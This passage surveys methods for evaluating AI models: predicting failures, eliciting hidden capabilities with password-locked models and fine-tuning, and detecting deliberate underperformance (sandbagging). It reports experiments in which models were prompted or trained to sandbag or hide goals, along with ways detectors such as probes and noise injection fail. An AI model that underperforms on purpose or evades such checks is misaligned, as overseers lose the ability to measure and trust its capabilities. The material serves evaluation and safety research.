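If the ratings capture why models fail, they should predict failures on items that nobody has tried yet. Zhou and colleagues trained a *random forest*, a large set of simple decision trees that vote, to predict from an item's ratings whether a given model would pass it. They compared it with two predictors that worked from the text of the question. One used standard numerical summaries of the words, and the other was a language model fine-tuned for the job. The measure is AUROC, where 0.5 is chance, averaged over the 15 models:

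| Items to predict | Demand ratings | Fine-tuned model | Word summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| New items from familiar tasks | 0.84 | about the same | lower |
| Tasks left out of training | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.74 |
| Benchmarks left out of training | 0.75 | much lower | much lower |

The probabilities predicted from the ratings were also well calibrated. They differed from the actual success rates by about 1 percentage point on average for familiar tasks and about 4 for unfamiliar benchmarks. An average score is no use for predicting success on individual items, because it assigns them all the same chance.

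This is good evidence that the ratings capture something about difficulty that carries over to new material, but weaker evidence that they identify the cause of each failure. Demands tend to rise together (the scale for learning and abstraction correlates above 0.8 with two others), so a predictor does equally well whichever of two correlated demands is responsible. With a score of 0.75 on unfamiliar benchmarks, where a diagnosis would be most useful, the predictor also misses many individual failures.

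To check the ratings directly, five people rated 900 items, with three people on each item. They discussed any item on which their ratings differed by two levels or more and settled the rest by majority. Agreement was measured with $r_{WG}$, which is 1 minus the ratio of the variance of the ratings to the variance of completely random ones. It averaged 0.83 among the people and 0.86 between their consensus and GPT-4o. Both figures show good agreement, but all five raters were co-authors of the study, and outsiders might read the rubrics differently.

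Using a language model to decide what is difficult for language models is also somewhat circular. Prunty and colleagues reply that the rating model only applies a rubric written by human experts. That helps, but a rater with a blind spot could still underrate the difficulty of items that involve it. A test by Zhou and colleagues answers the objection better. When they replaced GPT-4o as the rater with DeepSeek-V3, a model from a different company, agreement with the human consensus was 0.83 and the predictions were about as good. A much smaller Llama model did somewhat worse on both.

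The same ratings can show what a benchmark tests before anyone runs a model on it. Zhou and colleagues count a benchmark as sensitive to an ability if its items average at least level 2 on that scale and vary enough (a standard deviation of at least 1). They count it as specific if its items average below 2 on every scale it isn't supposed to measure. None of the 20 benchmarks did well on both. The Civil Service Examination benchmark is supposed to test logical reasoning, but it is sensitive to knowledge of applied and social sciences instead. MedCalcBench is supposed to test medical calculation, but it is sensitive only to the ability to find the relevant details in the text. A developer who responded to a low MedCalcBench score with more arithmetic training could be working on the wrong ability. But the researchers chose these cut-offs, and the relevant averages are only 2.1 and 2.0 for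 the Civil Service Examination and 2.0 for MedCalcBench, so a slightly higher cut-off would reverse both findings.

### Tendencies that can be too weak or too strong

Some wrong answers come from a tendency instead of a missing ability. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues' formula for propensities gives each item a range of tendencies within which a model succeeds, and they use the same kind of rubric to find the limits of that range. In their example, a model biased toward red must choose the pot with more money. If the red pot holds $100 and the blue pot holds $101, even a slight bias leads to failure. If the blue pot holds $200, only a strong bias does. A model that fails the first item and passes the second therefore has a mild bias toward red, and its failure isn't caused by an inability to compare numbers.

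The researchers wrote about 250 multiple-choice questions for each of four propensities: colour preference, risk aversion, introversion and ultracrepidarianism (answering beyond one's knowledge). The questions are deliberately easy, so that a wrong answer is more likely to reflect the propensity. GPT-4.1 rated the bands on a scale from −3 to +3. The researchers then gave twelve models system prompts that pushed them towards seven points on that scale, and estimated each model's position from the questions it got right and wrong.

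For most models and propensities, the estimates followed the prompts closely, with correlations of 0.9 or more. But Nvidia's Nemotron hardly responded to the prompts on introversion (0.12), and one version of Qwen 3 responded erratically on risk (0.41). Without any such prompt, Llama 3.2 scored −2.79 on risk, close to the reckless end of the scale. The correlations show that the scale can detect a tendency that researchers induced by prompting, but not that a model's unprompted score would stay the same in longer or more realistic tasks.

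Adding propensity ratings to the 18 capability ratings improves prediction slightly. On 360 reading questions, half of them unanswerable, it raised the average AUROC from about 0.67 to 0.69. On six ordinary benchmarks, the improvement was 0.019 when the benchmark was new to the predictor (p = 0.0068) and a negligible 0.0015 when it wasn't. Small gains are roughly what one should expect there, because most of the questions have little to do with risk or sociability. When a model scores low on a standard exam, capabilities are the first place to look. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues expect propensities to matter more for agents on long tasks and in social settings, but they haven't tested this.

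The October 2026 battery from Romero and colleagues extends the rubrics to propensities such as patience, need for power and conscientiousness, with 8,376 items that GPT-4o generated. Each item detects a tendency in only one direction, because every intended band runs to one end of the scale. This limits the battery's use for diagnosis, as an evaluator has to combine items for both directions to show that a model is neither too cautious nor too reckless. Diagnosis is also limited because the labels are least dependable where they need to be precise. On the items designed to separate a mild bias from none, the language model that checked the labels gave exactly the intended limits only 8% to 9% of the time, compared with 52% to 60% for the items designed to detect the strongest biases. The sets range from 48 items for conformity to 420 for many others, so the estimates won't be equally reliable.

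### Disabling part of the model

Ratings describe what an item appears to require, but a model may get to the answer some other way, for instance by remembering it. *Benchmark Profiling* (2025) tests what a model actually uses by interfering with the model. The procedure has three steps:

1. Run the model on a diagnostic set of questions for one ability, and rank its parameters, or weights, by how much a small change in each would affect the results.
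2. Set the top few percent of them to zero.
3. Run the original and the damaged model on a benchmark and compare their accuracy.

The comparison gives an *Ability Impact Score*, which measures how strongly the benchmark depends on the disabled ability. If disabling the parameters for deduction cut one benchmark from 70% to 45% and another only from 70% to 68%, the first would depend on deduction far more, whatever the two are called. This method comes closer than ratings do to meeting Borsboom's condition that differences in the attribute should *cause* differences in the results.

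The reasoning holds only if the damage is selective. Parameters often serve several purposes, and a model that has lost its ability to follow instructions or produce fluent text will do badly on everything. Setting the same number of randomly chosen parameters to zero would help as a control, as would checking that the damaged model still does well on diagnostic questions for other abilities. The method also requires access to the weights, so outside evaluators can't use it on most commercial models. Its results show what a benchmark score depends on in one particular model, and may differ for another.

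### Publishing results item by item

None of the analyses in this section is possible with only an average score. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues that evaluators should publish, for every item, the question, the exact input, the test conditions, the model's response and the score. Every test run produces this information, but most evaluators discard it once they have the total. To show that a common format is workable, the researchers built OpenEval, an archive of more than 10.7 million responses from 444 models to over 160,000 items.

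One of their examples is Task 15 of bAbI, a set of simple artificial puzzles. The task is supposed to test deduction. A typical item says, among other things, that wolves are afraid of mice and that Emily is a wolf, then asks what Emily is afraid of. When the researchers grouped items by which models passed them, the groups matched the correct answers. Nearly all the items with the answer "wolf" fell into one group, nearly all those with "sheep" into another, and most of those with "mouse" or "cat" into a third. Models apparently differ in which animal they tend to name as frightening. A model that tends to answer "wolf" will pass some items without any deduction and fail others for a reason that has little to do with logic. No one would think to break the results down by animal in advance, and finding the pattern afterwards requires the individual responses.

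One objection is that publishing the responses takes work and money. The models don't have to be run again, because the responses already exist, but someone has to convert them to the common format, check them and upload them. Shared software can do much of this. Maintaining a common archive is harder, because it takes steady funding and coordination from people who each benefit only a little.

The more serious objection is that published questions leak into training data, after which a high score may reflect only memory. The position paper replies that developers can filter known test items out of their training data, and that published responses help outsiders investigate suspected leaks. It also allows for hidden test sets, access for approved researchers only, and release after a fixed delay. Filtering works only if developers look for test items and remove them, and the remembered fixes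 in SWE-bench are a reason to doubt that they will. A compromise is to withhold each item's text but publish its results, its demand ratings and the reason each run ended, under an anonymous code. Outsiders could then draw demand curves, compare slices and count blocked requests, but they could not discover that an answer key is wrong.

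## Raising the score to find hidden capability

Dividing results into finer groups still shows only what the model did under one set of conditions. To learn what the model could have done, the evaluator has to change the conditions and run the items again. Researchers call this *elicitation*, and it ranges from rewording the instructions to training the model further.

Reliable success under one set of conditions shows that a model has a capability, but failure doesn't show that the model lacks it, because another attempt at elicitation might succeed. The best score so far is therefore a lower limit on what the model can do.

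Even the lower limit may be too high, because the best of many prompts, like the worst of many slices, may owe its score to chance. If a model has a 40% chance of passing each item, whatever the prompt, the best of 20 prompts on a 100-item test will typically score about 49%, so the winning prompt should also be rerun on new items.

A prompt can also supply the skill that the test is meant to measure. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) therefore counts a model as having a capability only if some "reasonable" prompt brings it out. For translating single French words, an instruction to imitate a professional translator is reasonable, but a prompt that includes a French–English dictionary isn't. If a reasonable prompt exists but the evaluator doesn't know it, the paper calls the capability *hidden* from that evaluator.

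### Paying students to try

Human exams have a similar problem when test-takers have no stake in the result. PISA, an international test of 15-year-olds, influences education policy, but the students gain nothing by doing well. In 2012 Shanghai ranked first in mathematics and the United States 36th. In *Measuring Success in Education*, Gneezy, List and colleagues (2017) tested whether differences in effort explained part of the gap.

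In one experiment, tenth-grade students had 25 minutes to answer 25 old PISA mathematics questions. The experiment randomly assigned 447 students at two American schools and 280 at three Shanghai schools to a paid or an unpaid group. Just before the test, each American in the paid group received an envelope with 25 one-dollar bills, and lost a dollar for every wrong or missing answer. Paid students in Shanghai had the same terms, with a comparable sum in renminbi. No students knew about the money in advance, so it could change how hard they tried but not how much mathematics they had learned.

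The payment raised American scores by about 1.4 to 1.6 questions. In Shanghai the estimated gain was about a quarter of a question, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The contrast between the countries remained when Gneezy and colleagues (2019) published the study in a journal with a fourth Shanghai school added.

The American gain came from more than extra guessing. Paid students attempted about 10 percentage points more of the questions in the second half of the test, where unpaid students left many blank. The share of attempted questions they got right was also about 4 points higher, whereas more guessing would have lowered it.

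Students at all levels attempted more questions when paid, but those with predicted scores below about 11 out of 25 hardly improved. Gneezy and colleagues suggest that these students didn't understand the material. The unpaid score was a fair measure of their ability but an underestimate for stronger students who hadn't been trying.

The lack of change in Shanghai is harder to interpret. Gneezy and colleagues take it to mean that students there were already working hard, but scores would also have stayed the same if the reward had failed to motivate them.

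The researchers estimated that the same effect on the real PISA would lift the United States from 36th to about 19th. The estimate compares paid Americans with unpaid students elsewhere, so the true change could be smaller if students in other countries would also respond to money. According to The Hechinger Report, Andreas Schleicher, a PISA official, rejected the inference that not paying students distorts international comparisons.

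### What each change can show

Evaluators of language models have no single incentive to offer. They have to remove particular causes of failure, and the options look like this, roughly from cheapest to most expensive:

| Change | Cause of failure it can remove | What a rise in score shows |
|---|---|---|
| Clearer instructions on format | The grader rejected good answers because of their form | The old score partly measured formatting |
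| Worked examples in the prompt | The model misread what the item asked for | The model can do the task after seeing the pattern, though the examples may have supplied some of the method |
| Tools and larger budgets | The model lacked equipment or hit a limit | The model can do the task with those resources |
| Repeated attempts | Bad luck on one run | The model succeeds some of the time |
| A version without safety refusals | The model declined the task | The model was declining tasks it could do |
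| Fine-tuning (further training on the task) | Most habits that hold performance down | The model either had the skill or learned it in training |

It helps to start with the easiest changes and make them one at a time, because fine-tuning on sample answers also teaches a model how to format an answer. If formatting was the only problem, an evaluator who fine-tuned first might report a hidden skill that a clearer instruction would have brought out.

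When tools raise a score, the improvement reflects the model and the tools together. A calculator will raise a model's arithmetic score without showing that the model can add. Raising the limit on time or text adds no outside help, so any improvement is better evidence of what the model itself can do.

Repeated attempts are easy to misread. If a model solves an item with probability $p$ on each independent attempt, its chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts is

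$$1 - (1-p)^k$$

If a model has a 5% chance of solving a problem on each independent attempt, it has a 64% chance of solving it at least once in 20 attempts. That figure is useful for software tasks, where a user can run the tests and keep the attempt that works. It is misleading if nobody can tell which of the 20 answers is right, and nearly meaningless for multiple-choice questions, because random guesses among four options have a 76% chance of including the right answer within five attempts.

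A model can also fail an item many times in a row and still have some ability to solve it. If it fails 20 times out of 20, its chance of success per attempt could still be as high as 14% (the upper 95% confidence limit). Lowering that limit to 1% takes about 300 failures in a row. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* describes the tasks between impossible and reliably solvable as the frontier of a model's learning. A benchmark that allows only one attempt per item can easily record these tasks as zeros.

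### Models with a known hidden skill

Fine-tuning can do more than the other changes, but it is hard to check how much of a hidden capability it recovers, because nobody knows how much hidden capability an ordinary model has. Greenblatt and colleagues avoided this problem by building *password-locked models*, which perform well when the prompt contains a set phrase and poorly otherwise.

To build one, they trained a model on two sets of examples:

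$$D = \{(x,\,y) : y \sim \pi_{\text{weak}}(x)\} \;\cup\; \{(\text{pwd}+x+\text{pwd},\;y) : y \sim \pi_{\text{strong}}(x)\}$$

Here $x$ is a problem and $y$ is the answer to imitate. The model learns to copy the answers of a strong model, $\pi_{\text{strong}}$, when given the password (pwd), and those of a weak model, $\pi_{\text{weak}}$, otherwise. For coding, the strong answers came from a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model and the weak ones from the much smaller Pythia-1B.

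The researchers then fine-tuned the locked model without using the password and compared its new score with the score that the password unlocks. For example, if a model scores 20% when locked, 60% with the password and 50% after fine-tuning, the training has recovered 30 of the 40 hidden points, or 75%.

On tasks with long answers, such as writing code or solving mathematics problems, a single good demonstration often closed most of the gap. MMLU, the multiple-choice test, required a few hundred demonstrations. One likely reason is that the letter of a correct option carries very little information, while a complete program shows in detail what good work looks like.

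The method did much less well in several other conditions:

- When the demonstrations came from Llama 7B, a weaker model, the locked model ended up better than Llama 7B but often far below its own hidden level. Adding more demonstrations didn't help.
- On critiques of faulty code, good demonstrations also left a large gap, probably because the model couldn't imitate their style well. Demonstrations from $\pi_{\text{strong}}$ itself closed nearly all of it.
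- Training on a subject outside the locked ones did little to unlock the rest.

The researchers also tried *reinforcement learning*, in which a model trains on rewards for its own answers. This method can be used when nobody can write a good demonstration but someone can recognise a good answer. In one version, the model wrote 640 answers per round and trained on the best 64, for 50 rounds. This recovered most of the hidden performance on code and critiques, provided that the locked model's visible answers were good enough to begin with. On mathematics, a model locked to imitate Pythia-1B produced too few correct solutions to learn from, and a model locked into random output never improved. An evaluator who saw only those two results would have wrongly concluded that the models lacked the ability.

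### How far the locked models resemble real ones

These results could be too optimistic about ordinary models. A password lock is a simple rule that a little training can overwrite, and the researchers had deliberately trained in the strong behaviour before hiding it. In an ordinary model, a hidden skill might depend on context in a more complicated way, or be less prominent. The UK AI Security Institute's *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) gives a similar warning about its own success with training, which also relied on password-locked models.

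Greenblatt and colleagues tested one version of this worry by training very small models with the lock in place from the start, on a toy task of applying chains of simple functions to numbers. Those models needed two to four times as much data to unlock as ones locked by later fine-tuning, but they all unlocked eventually, and the amount of data was still small.

Researchers have since tried to build locks that are harder to break. *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) points out that if a lock is trivial to open, opening it is little evidence that a method works. But a more aggressive lock can destroy the skill it is supposed to hide, and elicitation then fails because the skill is gone. Anyone who tests a method on a tougher lock therefore also needs to show that the skill survived, for example with a good score when the password is given.

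*Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026) describes a method that takes fewer resources than fine-tuning and works on the model's internal activity. It compares that activity in about 40 pairs of honest and suppressed answers, then measures how much capability it recovers on other questions. The tests include password-locked versions of eleven models. The main limitation for an evaluator is that the method needs honest answers for comparison. For the password-locked models, these came from runs with the password, which someone investigating an unexplained low score wouldn't have. The method also fell short on a locked model that had been trained further to disrupt its internal activity.

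### Revealing a skill or teaching it

The main objection to all evidence from fine-tuning is that training changes the model being tested. Suppose a model solves 20 of 100 chemistry problems, trains on 10,000 worked solutions and then solves 70. It may have had the skill all along or acquired it during training. A password-locked model has the skill by construction, but Greenblatt and colleagues accept that with an ordinary model it can be unclear which of these happened.

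Accuracy can't settle the question. A model with a latent skill and a model without it can start from the same score and reach the same score after training. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, propose measuring how much information the model had to absorb on the way. Let $\ell_i$ be the model's loss on training example $i$ just before it trains on that example. The loss is $-\log_2$ of the probability that the model gave to the right answer, so it is measured in bits. Let $L$ be the average loss of the finished model on new examples. The *excess description length* over $n$ examples is

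$$\text{EDL} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} (\ell_i - L)$$

Two models can both start at chance on four-option questions, a loss of 2 bits, and finish with a loss of 0.1 bits on new questions after training on 1,000. If the first model drops to 0.1 after a single example, its EDL is 1.9 bits. If the second improves steadily from 2 to 0.1, its excess loss averages 0.95 bits per question, so its EDL is about 950 bits. Their scores are identical before and after training, but the second model took in 500 times as much information, which suggests that the training taught it something.

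*Bits That Count* applies this measure to several families of language models, on tasks from arithmetic to reading comprehension. It reports that revealing a skill takes orders of magnitude less information than teaching one to a comparable level, and that a few bits from a single example can sometimes unlock much of a model's best performance. In controlled experiments, the pattern depended on whether the model already had relevant knowledge. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* instead limits training to 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters, out of the billions in a typical model. So few parameters leave very little room to store a new skill, yet changing them closed up to half of the gap between a pretrained model and its fine-tuned version.

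However, a quick rise doesn't prove that the model already had the skill. One example can teach a simple convention, such as answering with a letter instead of a sentence, and Donoway and colleagues show that learning a format produces its own burst of early improvement. Scores can also rise slowly when the model already has the knowledge. The password-locked models needed hundreds of MMLU questions to recover knowledge they certainly had. EDL is a better guide than a count of examples because it measures what the model absorbed from them, but the result still depends on the training method, and a poor method could make a latent skill look like a new one.

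Another test is to give the same training to a model known to lack the skill. If the model under investigation gains 50 points and the comparison model gains 5, most of the 50-point gain seems unlikely to come from new learning. A fair comparison is hard to find, because a model that lacks the skill is usually weaker in general and may learn more slowly. Its 5-point gain could therefore understate how much the stronger model learned. The best comparison would be a near-identical model whose training data left out the subject, but few outside evaluators could obtain one.

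The evaluator can also test the trained model on questions that differ from its training examples. Success on new questions of the same kind rules out memorised answers, but the model may still have learned a new method during training. Success in a different subject is stronger evidence of hidden capability, since a model can't learn the dates of European wars from examples in biology. Greenblatt and colleagues found that training on one category of mathematics problems completely unlocked the others. On MMLU, training on one group of subjects usually unlocked the rest about as well as training on all of them, though this varied by subject. This worked even when the subjects were locked with different passwords.

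In another check, the demonstrations were the weak model's own poor answers. Training on these slightly raised the score on two of the four tasks. Poor answers are very unlikely to have taught the skill, so the most likely explanation is that almost any training weakens the lock a little. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) provides related evidence from models without an artificial lock. It reports that training without any human-supplied answers matched or exceeded the results of training with human supervision. Because the training used no outside answers, the knowledge behind the improvement must have been in the model already, although practice could still have made the model better at using it.

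The distinction matters more for some purposes than others. Someone who wants to know why a model scored 20% needs to know whether it had the skill. Someone assessing a model whose weights are public may care more about how few resources it takes to reach 70%, because anyone with the weights could do it. Donoway and colleagues connect the two questions by noting that people with few resources may be able to unlock a latent skill, whereas teaching a missing one requires more.

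### Testing with safeguards off

Turning off a model's safeguards can mean removing the separate classifiers that block requests, or removing the refusals that training built into the model. Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share weights but have different classifiers, so comparing them can show the classifiers' effect. To test without the trained refusals, developers use a *helpful-only* model, a version that learned to follow instructions but didn't get the usual training to refuse harmful ones.

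*When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, a blog post from the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research, examines when results from a helpful-only model can serve as an upper limit on danger. A model that avoids harmful tasks probably avoids many of them, so helpful-only training that includes a few dangerous tasks should remove the habit in general. But a model that underperforms on purpose could do so only on the few tasks that matter most, and general training might never change its behaviour on those. Ruling this out requires separate evidence or fine-tuning on the dangerous task itself.

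Fine-tuning on the task is sensitive to the choice of training items. Suppose a developer has ten dangerous tasks, trains on five and tests on the other five. If the model holds back only on one of the test tasks, the training never penalises it. The developer could add similar tasks to the training set, but then a high score might mean that the training had taught the skill. Making the two sets more different reduces that risk but makes the training more likely to miss a hidden capability. Redwood Research offers no general solution to this trade-off.

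The quality of the demonstrations also affects how much ability fine-tuning reveals. Greenblatt and colleagues note that Anthropic's 2024 tests of Claude 3 for dangerous weapons and hacking skills used fine-tuning on demonstrations from an earlier Claude. Their own results with Llama 7B suggest that this can leave much of a model's ability hidden. Human demonstrations may also hold a model back, because the best strategy for a model can differ from the best for a person. Redwood Research gives the example of RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks on which AI agents checked their score about eight times as often as human experts did. Training an agent to work like those experts could make it worse.

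Evaluators also have to consider who might use the model after release. A developer can hire a *red team*, a group that tries to get dangerous performance out of the model with better prompts, tools and training. Redwood Research argues that a team of 100 full-time contractors could plausibly outdo any lone attacker, but not the whole community of researchers who will work on a downloadable model for years. The team's best score reflects only the methods available at the time. If the developer keeps control of the weights, it can repeat the tests as methods improve and restrict access if the score rises. Once the weights are public, it can't withdraw the copies, even if a later test reveals a new danger.

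No test on an ordinary model measures how much ability remains hidden after the best attempt to draw it out. With a password-locked model, the researchers could enter the password and see that fine-tuning on Llama 7B's demonstrations had not recovered the model's full ability. A developer with a helpful-only model sees only that further effort has stopped raising the score. That may mean the model has reached its limit, or that the demonstrations were too weak, the training method was unsuitable or the model was holding back. Redwood Research considers some shortfall tolerable if the developer leaves a safety margin, but the developer must judge how large to make it, since there is no password to reveal the actual shortfall.

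## Testing for deliberate underperformance

Psychologists also have to tell real inability from deliberate underperformance, because some people in court cases fake memory loss or poor eyesight. One of their methods relies on the fact that a person has to know the right answers to avoid them consistently.

### Scoring worse than a guesser

In a forced-choice test, examinees must pick one of the offered answers, even if they have to guess. *Eliciting Response Bias Within Forced Choice Tests to Detect Random Responders* (Orthey, Vrij and colleagues, 2019) explains the logic with two-option questions. People with a real impairment get about half of them right, while people who fake one and avoid the right answers get far fewer. A score well below chance is therefore evidence that the examinee has the knowledge they deny having. Psychologists call this use of forced-choice tests *symptom validity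 testing*.

*Effectiveness of the forced‐choice coin test for detecting malingering* (Tsuji, 2023) describes a theft suspect who appeared to have an intellectual disability. In more than ten trials, Tsuji showed him two small sets of coins and asked which was worth more. He chose the wrong set every time. A guesser has a 0.1% chance of being wrong ten times in a row, so the suspect almost certainly knew which set was worth more.

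The same calculation works for a model on a multiple-choice benchmark. On 200 items with four options each, a guesser gets 50 right on average, with a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{200 \times 0.25 \times 0.75} \approx 6.1$$

Suppose a model answers 30 of 200 four-option questions correctly. Random guessing would average 50, so this score is 3.3 standard deviations below average. Under the binomial distribution, a guesser has about a 0.04% chance of doing that badly. Steffens, Steffens and Marcrum (2020), in *Chance-level hit rates in closed-set, forced-choice audiometry*, recommend using this distribution rather than a fixed chance rate because guessers' scores vary. On this test, a score anywhere from 38 to 62 would be unremarkable for a guesser.

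The score also gives a rough estimate of how much the model is hiding. If the model can answer a share $k$ of the questions, deliberately gets all of those wrong and guesses the rest, its expected score is $50(1-k)$. A score of 30 then implies that it can answer 40% of the questions. The true share could be higher, because the model may also have answered some of those questions correctly.

A score at or above chance, however, doesn't rule out faking. Orthey and colleagues report that a substantial proportion of fakers deliberately answer at random, which the test doesn't detect. *Current Research and Potential Applications of the Concealed Information Test* suggests that random answers may be hard to produce for someone who knows the right ones, so some examiners also look for patterns in the sequence of answers. A model that could score 80% could also aim for 45%, which is still well above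 the 25% expected from guessing.

Some tests for people use a higher threshold. In the Test of Memory Malingering, which *A Review of Approaches to Detecting Malingering in Forensic Contexts* describes, people see 50 drawings and then pick each one out of a pair. Guessing gets about 25 right, but examiners suspect faking at 45 or below because people with real impairments find the task easier than fakers expect. The equivalent for a model would be a set of very easy items that much weaker models pass. As *The effect of coaching on the simulated malingering of memory impairment* points out, this works only if test-takers don't realise how easy the items are, and a model whose training data includes descriptions of such tests may realise it.

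A low score from a model is also harder to interpret than one from a person. Symptom validity tests use questions on which someone who doesn't know the answer can only guess. But benchmark writers often include tempting wrong options, so a model with a common misconception could score below chance without deliberately underperforming. Errors in the answer key could have the same effect.

### Small models told to do badly

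Cacioli (April 2026), in *Below-Chance Blindness*, tried the method on three small language models. The questions had ten options, so chance was 10%. Each model answered 500 questions in each of physics, law, psychology and economics, once under ordinary instructions and once after being told to underperform deliberately, as if it were a much weaker model. Cacioli decided in advance that the method would pass if at least 3 of the 12 combinations of model and subject scored significantly below chance. None did, and the lowest score was 15.6%.

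Two of the models, Qwen-2.5-7B and Phi-3.5-mini, largely ignored the instruction and gave the same answers as before to most questions. Llama-3-8B followed it, and its physics score fell from 27.4% to 16.6%. But it did worse by favouring the middle of the list, choosing option E for 31.8% of its answers and option F for 26.1%. A model that picks positions without regard to their content will still be right about a tenth of the time, so picking this way can't push a score below chance.

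When Cacioli instead asked for the option *least likely* to be correct, Qwen's score in economics fell to 2.4% and Phi's to 3.0%. Both models could identify many of the right answers and avoid them, but an instruction to "underperform" didn't lead them to do so.

The benchmark's options were in a fixed order, which might have caused the preference for E and F. In a second April study, *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging*, Cacioli (2026) shifted each question's ten options by a random number of places. Llama still chose E about half the time. It scored 72.1% when the right answer was at E, nearly double its honest average of 38.0%, and 4.3% when the right answer was at A. The model was still using some of its knowledge, since choosing E half the time regardless of content would have given only about 50% on the questions with the right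 answer at E.

The evidence for a position habit comes from these overall figures. A test on individual questions, which Cacioli had planned in advance, was inconclusive. Llama chose the same letter before and after the move on 37.3% of the questions, below the 50% Cacioli had required.

Cacioli suggests checking how evenly a model spreads its answers over the positions. If $p_j$ is the share of answers at position $j$, the normalised entropy is

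$$H = -\frac{1}{\ln 10}\sum_{j=1}^{10} p_j \ln p_j$$

The measure of how evenly a model spreads its answers across the ten positions is 1 if the model uses them all equally and 0 if it uses only one. Llama's value fell from 0.972 to 0.681 when it was instructed to underperform. This check is easy to run and needs only the model's answers, but so far it has worked on one small model that followed one blunt instruction. Nobody knows how often other unusual prompts would cause the same drop in a model that is not deliberately underperforming.

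### Adding noise to the weights

Evaluators who can alter a model's weights can also test for sandbagging by adding small random numbers to them, as Tice, Kreer and colleagues (2024) do in *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models*. This noise should rarely help a model that is already doing its best. In a sandbagging model, it may disrupt the underperformance before it destroys the skill, in which case the score rises.

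They increased the noise in about a hundred small steps, repeated this with five sets of random numbers, and calculated an improvement ratio:

$$\phi = \frac{m}{b}$$

Here $b$ is the score without noise and $m$ is the best score at any noise level. A model that went from 30% to 45% would have a ratio of 1.5. Some of their results show how widely the ratio varies:

| Model and test | Reason for underperforming | Ratio, normal conditions | Ratio, underperforming |
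|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-medium, school science | Instruction to answer wrongly | 1.03 | 10.29 |
| Llama-3-8B, WMDP | Instruction to answer wrongly | 1.07 | 1.18 |
| DeepSeek Math 7B, GSM8K | Password lock | 1.00 | 5.00 |
| Mistral Large, GSM8K | A note about deployment | 1.08 | 1.52 |

The tenfold improvement is less impressive than it looks. A score can't exceed 100%, so Phi-3-medium must have started below 10% on questions where guessing yields about 25%. The below-chance test would have caught this without adding noise to the model. Even noise that wiped out all the model's knowledge would have raised its score to about 25%, at least a 2.5-fold improvement. The instructions probably explain why this model fell below chance and Cacioli's didn't. Tice and colleagues told the Phi-3 models to answer the vast majority of the questions incorrectly.

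The results on GSM8K, a set of mathematics problems, are more convincing because the model has to work out a number, and a damaged model is very unlikely to raise its score by guessing.

A simple classifier using only the ratio distinguished sandbagging models from normal ones with 96.2% accuracy, including on models it hadn't trained on. But because the ratio uses the best of hundreds of runs, luck alone will raise it a little. Llama-3-8B had a ratio of 1.14 on GSM8K under normal conditions, close to its 1.18 on WMDP when underperforming.

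The method did worse when the UK AI Security Institute tried it on two password-locked models. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* reports an average ratio of 1.09 on the tests where the models underperformed and 1.04 on the others. The ratios overlapped so much that an evaluator could easily mistake one kind of test for the other. The method is also expensive for long agent tasks because it needs many repeated runs.

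### Probes of internal activity

If a model internally represents the difference between honest and dishonest answers, a probe might detect sandbagging even when the answers show no sign of it. Researchers usually train the probe on statements the model made after being told to be honest or dishonest, then apply it during the capability test.

A probe can also learn to detect some other difference between the two groups. In *Stress-Testing Sandbagging Detection Under Adaptive Attack*, Soopal, Agrawal and colleagues (2026) trained a probe to tell a sandbagging model from the model it came from. It separated the two perfectly, but it also flagged 99% of the examples from models with harmless fine-tuning, because it had learned to recognise fine-tuning. Using a harmless fine-tuned model for comparison solved the problem within one training run, but the resulting probes met the researchers' standard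 on only one of five new runs. More generally, detectors that work on a fixed example of sandbagging can fail against an adapted one.

In *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025) found a direction in the internal activity of Llama-3.3-70B that partly separates test prompts from real use (an AUROC of 0.82). They then told the model to underperform on 1,000 WMDP questions about hazardous knowledge, and its accuracy fell from 58.6% to 15.6%. That is far below the 25% expected from guessing, so the below-chance test can work on a larger model.

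Pushing the model's internal activity along the probe's direction recovered less than 5% of the lost accuracy. Adjusting individual features picked out by another interpretability method recovered up to 25%. Adding a sentence about being in deployment to the prompt recovered 83%, which brought the score back to about 51%. The feature adjustments may be less specific than they seem, because adjusting a feature for Japanese emoticons recovered 21.8%. Some of the improvement may have come from disturbing the model in almost any way, as with random noise.

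### The same items in different contexts

An evaluator can test for deliberate underperformance without access to the model's internals by running the same items twice, once unchanged and once with a statement that high scores will have bad consequences for the model. The statement doesn't make the questions harder, so a large drop in the score would be suspicious.

The comparison should be item by item. Let $b$ now be the number of items that the model passes only in the plain context, and $c$ the number that it passes only with the statement. McNemar's test uses

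$$\chi^2 = \frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c}$$

If 30 of 200 items go from pass to fail and 10 go from fail to pass, McNemar's test statistic is (30 − 10)² / (30 + 10) = 10. Ordinary variation between runs would produce a difference at least that large only about 0.2% of the time. The extra text might still have distracted the model, so the evaluator should also try a harmless statement of the same length.

A model may not believe a statement that it is being tested for dangerous capabilities. In *Propensities Please*, Haroen, Lorkowski and colleagues (2026) used a prompt to give Kimi K2.6 a hidden goal, then presented ordinary data-analysis questions as part of such a test. Kimi sandbagged on 43% of the questions, and in about half of the runs it expressed doubt about the test's purpose in its written reasoning. After the researchers fine-tuned it on invented documents that made the claim more credible,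 the rate of sandbagging rose to 96%. Without the claim, Kimi never sandbagged, before or after the fine-tuning.

The unchanged results in the plain context are good evidence that the fine-tuning didn't simply damage Kimi's skill. The experiment shows that the method can expose a tendency the researchers put there, but it doesn't measure how often Kimi would sandbag without the prompt. Haroen and colleagues also caution that finding no difference between the contexts wouldn't prove a model honest, because the model may not have believed the documents.

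Asking the model directly is much easier but unreliable. *Did you lie?* (2026) asked ordinary models 11 yes-or-no questions about sandbagging. Llama-3.3-70B gave 3 false confessions, including one that its developers had trained it to underperform on certain evaluations. The smaller Llama-3.1-8B gave 6.

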